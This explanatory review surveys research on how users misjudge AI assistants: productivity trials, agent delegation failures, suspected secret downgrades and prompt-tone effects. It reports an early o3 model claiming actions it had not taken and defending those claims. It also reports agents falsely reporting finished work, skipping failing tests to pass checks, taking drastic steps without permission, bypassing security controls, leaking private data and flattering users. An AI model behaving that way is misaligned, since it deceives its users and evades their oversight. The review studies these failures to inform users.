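*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) began at a workshop where about 45 software engineering researchers listed confusions they had seen among programmers. The team then added to the list from published studies and their own experience. One team member knew of a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask for a progress update. Another had a colleague who believed that uploading a data file would stop a chatbot from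 making things up about that data.

The team then read 500 randomly chosen conversations about Python programming from the WildChat collection. WildChat's chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, could not search the web, run code, open files, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so any request that depended on one of these abilities was a sign of a possible misconception. The researchers excluded 92 conversations that were not in English or not about Python, which left 408. At least two researchers agreed on a likely misconception in 50 of these, or about 12%. The table shows the most common kinds, and a conversation could contain more than one.

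| What the request assumed | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the web | 20 | Write a program to detect fractures in the images at this link |
| Finding errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 | Remove all errors from this program |
| Working out algebra | 7 | Give the value of this expression |
| Running code | 4 | Run the program with the input 5 |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 4 | Redo the previous problem in dollars and cents |
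| Images or graphs | 3 | Give me a weather chart for the port of Genoa |
| Access to the user's computer | 3 | Say where the program tried to download a file |

The 12% figure is rough. When three other members of the team labelled a sample of these conversations, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 0.8 counts as strong. They often disagreed about what a request revealed. A user who writes "remove all errors" may think the chatbot will test the program, or may only have found that this wording gets better code. Logs also don't reveal beliefs behind requests that look possible to fulfil. For example, some programmers ask a chatbot to explain its code and treat the explanation as a check, although it can be wrong even about code the chatbot has just written.

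Several of these beliefs have since become true of many products. OpenAI released a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default feature. Many chatbots now search the web, and some remember earlier conversations. Programming tools such as Cursor include an agent that can search and edit a user's files, run commands and debug programs. But no tool can be guaranteed to remove every error, since a test run reveals only the errors that occur in that run. A chatbot may also still describe an uploaded file incorrectly.

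Users in 2023 needed to know whether a chatbot could run code, but today they often need to know whether it did so this time, which can be harder to find out. O'Brien and colleagues quote an analysis which found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model frequently claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and defended those claims when challenged. Because a chatbot's answers about itself may be false, they recommend that chatbots show, outside the chat, which features they have and which commonly expected ones they lack.

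### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Experienced programmers should have a better idea of what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

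Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025. At the end of the study, developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

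| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer would expect to take 76 minutes with it and afterward estimate 80, but would actually take 119. The margin of error is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end contradicts the developers' belief that they had saved a fifth of their time.

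The developers could often tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times when AI was not allowed and 0.64 when it was. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Everyday work gives little chance to correct this mistake, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and can't compare the two times. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter.

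Being allowed to use AI should not slow down developers who know when it helps, since they can work by hand when it doesn't. The slowdown therefore suggests that developers often used AI when they would have been faster without it. Some said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but they slowed down about as much as the rest.

Becker and colleagues found four other likely causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were huge and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They slowed down more on tasks they knew better. The result is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects beginners or people starting small projects.

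### What METR's follow-up changes

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, tasks took the original ten an estimated 18% less time, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits an estimated 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

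The true saving is probably larger, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put others off. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

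The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a guide to current tools. The finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up may have held up better. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean tasks took 67% less time. For the original ten developers, even the most favourable end of the margin of error was 38% less time. The respondents did different work with newer tools, so this comparison can't show that they were wrong, but a threefold gain is far beyond anything METR's experiments have measured.

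Survey respondents also estimated how much AI increased the value of their work. The median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some optional tasks quick. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed it. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

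METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned caution from the first trial, doubted themselves too much, or done work that AI helps with less. The survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The survey also had a response rate of about 2% among people METR contacted by email, so its respondents may be unusually interested in AI.

### Simple tasks that take longer with a chatbot

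People may also misjudge how much AI helps with jobs much smaller than maintaining a million lines of code. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total, using 24 tasks that people can do in under five minutes. Each task had an easy version and a harder one, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. The chatbot was GPT-4o.

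In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot. The two samples had 307 people in common.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but the chatbot's badly. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easy versions, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Across all the tasks, writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole job to take. Other participants, who imagined getting help from a highly intelligent person instead, expected to save only about 11 seconds, so they did not assume that every kind of help would be fast.

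In another study, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, although a separate group had said they would prefer AI on only 33%. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people had said they would want AI, but 21% to 54% used it. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they rely on AI. The setting may explain part of this gap, because the chatbot was directly below the answer box and some participants tried it out of curiosity or to check their own answer.

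Using the chatbot did not correct people's beliefs. In the third study, participants who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had to do the first two alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. As in METR's trial, participants had tried each task in only one way, either with AI or alone. The researchers measured the effect immediately, so it may have been a brief habit.

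### Saving time and getting the right answer

None of these times measures how often AI is right. A chatbot can add 27 and 56 correctly and still waste the time of someone who could have done it in her head. It can also take seconds to write a report that contains a serious mistake. A user who says "AI is good at this" may mean either that it is fast or that it is accurate, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

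Yu and colleagues separated speed from quality by discarding wrong or poor-quality answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. The chatbot may therefore have slightly improved the answers while saving almost no time, though the study was not designed to test that.

METR's trial measured many AI errors as added working time. Developers had to get their code past the project's usual review, and the measured time included making the changes that reviewers requested. When a developer or reviewer caught an AI mistake, the time spent fixing it counted against the AI. A mistake that everyone missed added no time, although the paper reports that code accepted by these projects rarely contains mistakes.

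Outside an experiment, the person who saves time may not be the one who has to fix the errors. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) had grown several times faster. The rise in bugs per developer might only mean that each developer wrote more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, unless pull requests had also grown larger. The data are observational, so something other than AI may have contributed. A developer who looks only at her own output could still think AI was an unqualified success while her colleagues spent longer reviewing her code.

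### Failures that users of agents describe

Agents add another way for work to go wrong because they choose and carry out the steps themselves. An agent might fix the bug it was given but delete a file the programmer wanted to keep. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines delegation failures, its term for cases in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect or want. It excludes cases in which the agent lacked the ability to do the job.

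The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Many came from communities for programmers. With the help of GPT-5.1, the researchers found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted the failures into 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
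| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| False reports | 17.3% | The agent reports updating 15 files but has left one unchanged |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | The agent gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and reservation times |
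| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent marks them to be skipped |

Because shares of complaints don't show how common a failure is, Mittal and colleagues also recruited 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of whom worked in software engineering. Each participant first described a failure from memory, then read short scenarios about five of the 23 types. For each type, they said whether it had happened to them and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

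Participants often failed to recall types of failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific delegation failure unprompted, and together they mentioned 14 types. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised all 23 types between them. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recognised a type had almost no correlation with how often they recalled it (-0.06) or with the number of Reddit complaints about it (0.03). People who base their theories of agents on the failures they remember or read about online may therefore watch for the wrong ones.

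Participants rated two types of failure as the most serious: agents getting around security controls (4.2 out of 5) and agents exposing private information (4.1). They were much less worried about an agent that stops too early (2.4), asks for permission it doesn't need (1.9) or is wrong about which tools it has (1.8). In general, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation of -0.61). The failures they considered both serious and hard to notice included false reports of completed work, drastic steps taken without permission, and work handed to other agents without authorisation.

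This makes the figures on experience hard to interpret. Only five of 17 raters said one of their agents had bypassed a security control, and one of 14 had experienced an information leak. These failures may be rare, or the raters may have missed them. Raters who had experienced a type of failure also rated it easier to notice and less serious than other raters did. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users know practical ways to deal with it. But this group excludes anyone whose agent failed in the same way without them noticing.

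The noticeability ratings are also opinions about a written scenario that already makes the failure plain. Nobody tested whether the participants would notice the failure in a long record of an agent's actions. Each type had only 14 to 17 raters, so small differences between types mean little.

Several participants had already changed how they worked. One, whose agent had changed more than he asked for, began inspecting every change himself "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Across all groups, people who had experienced a failure most often responded by rewriting their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures they described. That could help when the agent misunderstood the request, but it doesn't protect against a false report that the job is finished.

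### OpenAI's success rates by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed when they help the company's own staff with AI research. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

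An OpenAI researcher who knew only the 46% figure would trust agents too little with monitoring a training run and far too much with writing serving code. The common belief that AI fails on technical subjects would not help her predict which task agents handle better, because both are technical.

The definition of success matters too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts excluded uncertain outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. Excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the November figures also exclude unclear outcomes, they are similarly uncertain.

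OpenAI's rates and the Reddit shares measure different things, so neither can be subtracted from the other or used to check it. OpenAI counted tasks, while Mittal and colleagues counted complaints. OpenAI's staff were using their own company's agents on AI research, while the Reddit users used many different products and wrote most of their posts before those agents existed. The two sources also define failure differently. An agent that repairs a program but edits ten unrelated files might succeed by OpenAI's measure and still commit a delegation failure. An agent that tries a hard problem, gets nowhere and honestly says so has failed at the task, but Mittal and colleagues would not count that as a delegation failure.

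The two kinds of evidence are more useful together for deciding what to check, because the danger depends on both how often an agent fails and how many of its failures the user would miss. Suppose a user gives agents 100 monitoring tasks and 100 tasks writing serving code. At OpenAI's rates, they fail on 21 of the monitoring tasks and 75 of the coding tasks. Suppose also that she notices half of the monitoring failures, because a missed warning looks the same as having nothing to report, and that tests expose 90% of the coding failures. She would then miss about ten monitoring failures and seven or eight coding failures. With these invented detection rates, monitoring would leave her with more hidden mistakes, even though agents do it far better.

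## Beliefs about secret downgrades and special prompt wording

When a chatbot or agent that used to work well starts to fail, some users conclude that the company has secretly weakened it, perhaps to save money. Others believe they get more accurate answers if they are polite, make threats, offer a tip or tell the chatbot it is an expert. Both beliefs are ways to explain why an AI can do a task well one day and badly the next.

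### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, one widely viewed claim was that OpenAI had weakened it to save computing time and money. OpenAI denied this, and people who believed the claim took the denial as gaslighting. The software developer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of its flaws.

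*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. The table shows some results from the paper's revised version.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches | 1% | 38% |
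| Programs that passed the tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |

The June version wrote better programs but put formatting marks around them, and the testing site rejected anything that wasn't pure code. A programmer who copied the code by hand would have found the new version better, while a company whose software ran the output automatically would have found it broken.

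GPT-4's drop in accuracy at identifying prime numbers also came largely from a change in how it responded. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version's responses averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four, usually just "[No]". The June version called almost every number composite, which was right half the time because half the numbers were composite. Without the request to think step by step, the March version had scored only 60%.

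The paper originally tested only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. It argued that neither version could really do the task, so GPT-4's behaviour had changed but the model had not lost any ability.

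That may go slightly too far. In the revised edition, half the numbers were composite and the March version still scored 84%. The results probably differ because the reply left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could often identify the easy ones, while the June version, given the same prompt, made no attempt to.

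Users whose prompts have stopped working benefit little from the model still having the ability. But these tests can't show whether GPT-4 got worse overall, which Zou told Scientific American was very difficult to say, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The tests also provide no evidence about OpenAI's motives.

### What Anthropic found when users complained

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse and less consistent answers. Anthropic's account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traced the reports to three overlapping faults. In spring 2026, users complained again, about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes to the product and said the underlying models had not been affected.

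| What happened | When | What users could notice | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to early September 2025 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | No |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | No |
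| A software fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to mid-September 2025 | The same prompt worked once and then failed | No |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | It seemed less intelligent | Yes, to reduce delays |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | One deletion was, the rest were a bug |
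| An instruction told Claude Code to write less | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Worse code | The instruction was, the harm was not |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than one request in 200,000.

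Anthropic took about a month to fix that fault, although complaints jumped on the day it got worse. Staff didn't at first connect the jump with the server change. The standard tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault had different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

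Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 and had reversed the last change by April 20. Its staff again could not reproduce the problems at first. Many were not using the public version of Claude Code, and an unrelated change to the display hid the deletion bug in most sessions. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop.

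The users were therefore right that something had gone wrong. By then some had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison (2026), who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, wrote that the complaints about this tool were based on real problems.

### The symptom and the motive

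The users' explanation for the symptoms, that Anthropic was secretly reducing quality to save money, has less support. In 2025, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Users had some reason to suspect it, since the company had been short of capacity. Its head of reliability, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Outsiders can't check the denial because they can't see what Anthropic's servers were doing. But the faults Anthropic described explain odd details such as the Thai characters, which a plan to save money would not.

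The 2026 case is closer to what users suspected. Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and this may be literally true. But it had knowingly made Claude Code reason less by default, after its own tests showed that this slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. The change was not secret, because Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most didn't. A user who missed the message and thought, "They've made it dumber to save on computing," would have been right that the change was deliberate, though Anthropic's stated reasons were long delays and users' own usage limits.

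Complaints alone could not have shown whether performance had dropped, because some users will have a bad week even if nothing changes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of a programmer's tasks, and she gives it 20 tasks a week. It will fail at four in an average week, but at seven or more in about one week in 12. Among 10,000 such programmers, nearly 900 would have a week that bad by chance, and some would complain. A real drop of three percentage points would add less than one failure a week for each programmer, which nobody could detect from her own work.

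Specific reports are much better evidence of a fault than a general sense of decline. Ordinary variation in quality doesn't explain foreign characters in an English answer, or an agent that loses track of why it made an edit whenever its user takes a break. Anthropic credited people who sent such reports, or posted examples that others could reproduce, with helping it find the faults. Engineers can use these reports whatever the user believes about the company's motives.

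### Politeness, orders and insults

People who thank or threaten a chatbot are treating it as they might treat a person. There is some reason to think this could work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) points out that models learn from text that people wrote, and that offers of money strongly affect people, so such offers might affect models too.

The Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School test popular advice about prompts. In their *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers asked each question 100 times with each wording.

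Neither "please" nor an order worked better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were each tested with both wordings on the share of questions they got right every time, at least 90% of the time and at least 51% of the time. Only one of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. At the 51% threshold, GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher with "please" than with the order. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with the order at the same threshold, but that difference could be due to chance.

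On individual questions, however, the wording sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and answered another correctly 63 points more often with the other wording. Meincke and colleagues could not explain these differences, which largely cancelled out across the 198 questions.

GPT-4o also gave different answers to the same prompt, even with its randomness setting at zero. With the standard prompt, it got about 30% of the questions right all 100 times and about 47% right at least 51 times. So for roughly one question in six, it was usually but not always right. Someone who asks such a question once with "please" and once without may get two different answers even if "please" has no effect.

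One wording change did have a consistent effect. When the researchers removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points, though the share it usually got right hardly changed. Testing with only one prompt is therefore risky, and Zhou and colleagues worded every question in their *Nature* study 15 ways.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested a stronger contrast in tone on 1,446 questions in six subjects, including anatomy and law. The polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each question ten times in each of these tones and in a neutral one.

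Of the 54 comparisons between two tones in one subject, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The largest difference was 3.2 points. In three of the four, the rude version did worse than the neutral one, and in the fourth, politeness made GPT-4o mini worse at philosophy. After the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, the few differences that were still significant all showed rude prompts scoring lower, by one to two points. Insulting some models may lower their scores slightly, but not enough for a user to notice.

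Smaller tests have produced more striking advice about tone. Cai and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Mind Your Tone* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. That test had 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) found instead that joyful or encouraging prompts made answers more accurate, but also made the model more likely to flatter the user. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that the best tone depended on both the model and the language.

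### Telling a chatbot that it is an expert

Giving a model a relevant expert role, such as "You are an expert in tax law", may be more useful than adding "please" because the role relates to the subject of the question. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles with nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks when given a fairly specialised role. But Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22% of tasks when given a very narrow expert role, and improved on half as many.

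The researchers also assigned the models irrelevant traits, either a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual risk because the researchers deliberately looked for the most harmful of 12 names and six colours. Still, it suggests that part of an expert role's effect may have little to do with expertise.

Newer work suggests that giving a model a role mainly changes how it writes its answer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles lowered the accuracy of six models on multiple-choice questions but improved their answers in five of eight categories of a conversation test, including writing and extracting information from text. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made little difference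 to overall quality, as judged by an AI, but changed the character of the answers. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology.

When a role prompt makes an answer sound more like a specialist's, a user could easily conclude that the prompt also made it more accurate. In the experiments on explanations, people trusted longer answers more but did not get better at telling which were right.

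### How a useless phrase can seem to work

Suppose a user asks two kinds of question equally often and can tell when an answer is wrong. On the first kind, the chatbot is right 20% of the time if she says "please" and 80% of the time if she says "I order you". On the second kind, the figures are reversed. These 60-point swings are about as large as the biggest ones measured at Wharton. Overall, the chatbot is right 50% of the time with either wording.

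She normally says "please" and gives an order only after a wrong answer. The table shows the results after 100 questions of each kind.

| | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to "please" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, right when she tries an order | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Of these, right if she had just said "please" again | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose a user repeats her 100 failed questions as orders, and the chatbot answers 68 of them correctly. She concludes that chatbots respond to firmness. A second user, who normally gives orders and says "please" only after a failure, will also see 68 of his 100 failed questions answered correctly, and he will conclude that chatbots respond to courtesy. Neither user repeats questions that the chatbot answered correctly the first time, so neither sees the right answers that the new wording would have spoiled, including 68 of hers.

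Both have accidentally found a useful habit. After a wrong answer, a different wording may work better than the same one, and in this example it would correct about twice as many failures. But they are wrong to credit the particular phrase and to expect it to help on a new question. Accuracy on most real questions varies much less with wording, so rewording would help less than it does here.

### Why complaints add up and prompting tips do not

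A fault in a company's system affects many people during the same few days. Their reports can support each other even if each is weak evidence, and engineers can compare the dates with a list of recent changes. People can't find a similarly stable pattern in a phrase whose effect reverses from one question to the next. In controlled experiments, the people who learned where an AI failed had a pattern that stayed the same and quick feedback on every answer. People mostly share prompting tips that seemed to work, and nearly any phrase will seem to work for some users.

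A user could test either belief by saving a few dozen tasks with answers she has checked. To look for a downgrade, she would run each task several times now and several times a month later, with the same settings. To test a special phrase, she would run each task several times with it and several times without it, including the tasks the chatbot already gets right.

The two beliefs also carry different risks when wrong. Someone who wrongly suspects a downgrade may waste time checking good answers or cancel a useful subscription. A user may also file a tax return without checking the AI's answer, wrongly thinking that adding "you are an expert tax adviser" to the prompt made it reliable.

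## Teaching users where a model fails

Users who work out for themselves where an AI fails have only a few cases to learn from. A researcher can run the model on thousands of questions with known answers and tell users what the errors have in common. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide this kind of teaching into four steps:

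1. Run the model on questions with known answers and separate out the ones it gets wrong.
2. Look for groups of similar questions on which it often fails, and describe each group in words.
3. Turn the descriptions into advice, such as "do not use the model for linear equations", and let users practise applying it.
4. Test whether the users have improved.

They wanted to know why the first study to carry out all four steps had helped people looking at photographs but not people using a chatbot.

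### Traffic lights and exam questions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. The researchers first had 25 people do this with and without the AI, to find out when they relied on it too much or too little. A program then converted each photo into a list of numbers, so that similar photos had similar lists, and picked out the ten groups of similar photos for which people most needed to change how much they relied on the AI.

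A language model described each group in a sentence. To improve a description, the program looked for photos outside the group that seemed to match the description and photos inside the group that did not, and the language model used them to revise it. For a group of empty highways at night, the first description did not mention that there were no cars. The language model corrected this after comparing the group with a busy city street. The researchers wanted written descriptions because only half the participants in one of their earlier studies had accurately described where a simulated AI failed.

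Each lesson began with a photo. The user gave an answer and learned whether she and the AI were right. She then read a description of the photo's group, the accuracy of people and the AI on that group, and advice on whether to use the AI for it. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

The second task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of right answers in each task. Some participants also saw on-screen advice about whether to use the AI for the current case.

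| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and advice on screen, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photos by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points but made no difference on the exam questions. The on-screen advice did not clearly help in either task.

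The descriptions may not have produced the gain on the photos. One of the ten groups was "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit almost any picture taken from a car. Other participants practised on example photos with feedback but read no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The difference between 80.4% and 82.6% is well within the margin of error, so much of the benefit may have come from practice.

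Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons failed on exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people seldom gained by overruling it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, for example because the question didn't specify which president, so users may already have had some of the warning that the lessons were supposed to give.

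### Which patterns are worth teaching

Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5's errors had no patterns to teach. If a model fails on hundreds of unrelated kinds of question, no list of its failures will be short enough to remember. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to judge whether a group of questions is worth a lesson:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

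error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test. In one group of questions, it gets 30 wrong and 20 right, so the group's coverage is 0.30 and its error ratio is 1.5. A user who stops using the model for those questions avoids 30 of the 100 errors and gives up 20 right answers.

A broad group, such as "complex problem solving", might contain 90 of a model's 100 errors but also 900 right answers. Its coverage would be 0.90, but its error ratio would be only 0.1, and users who avoided the group would give up ten right answers for every error they avoided.

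Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong on at least one in three attempts. They used existing groups from two question sets, the subjects in MMLU and the school standards in MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 mathematics problems.

Teachable groups did exist. In MMLU's health questions, two subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 36.7% of its errors there. Every mathematics subject passed, so one lesson, "do not use it for these mathematics questions", would have covered all of the mathematics errors. In MathCAMPS, five standards passed and accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. The researchers excluded one standard as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, although users would probably want to know about a failure like that first.

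They then tested whether automatic methods could find these groups without seeing the labels. A second model, o3-mini, rated how well the generated descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method was to show GPT-4o the questions a model got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25.

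A description that scores 3 usually leaves out something important. For abstract algebra, the older method described the group as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would hardly help a user recognise an algebra question. The scores also measure only whether a method found the known groups, so a method that found them all and invented several others could still score well and teach users false lessons along with true ones.

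### Predicting when the model will fail

Mozannar and colleagues judged their lessons by how many questions people and the AI got right together. But someone can learn where a model fails without being able to answer the questions any better herself. Suppose GPT-3.5 gets four out of ten algebra questions right. A user who has learned to distrust it on algebra, but knows no algebra herself, will get two or three right by guessing among four options, so her score falls even though she understands the model better.

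Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict the model's failures. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, would not use it, or were uncertain. Participants then studied the descriptions from the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment and answered the same questions again. Eighteen participants did better the second time. The effect size was 0.88, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large.

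The results varied widely by subject. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of them.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
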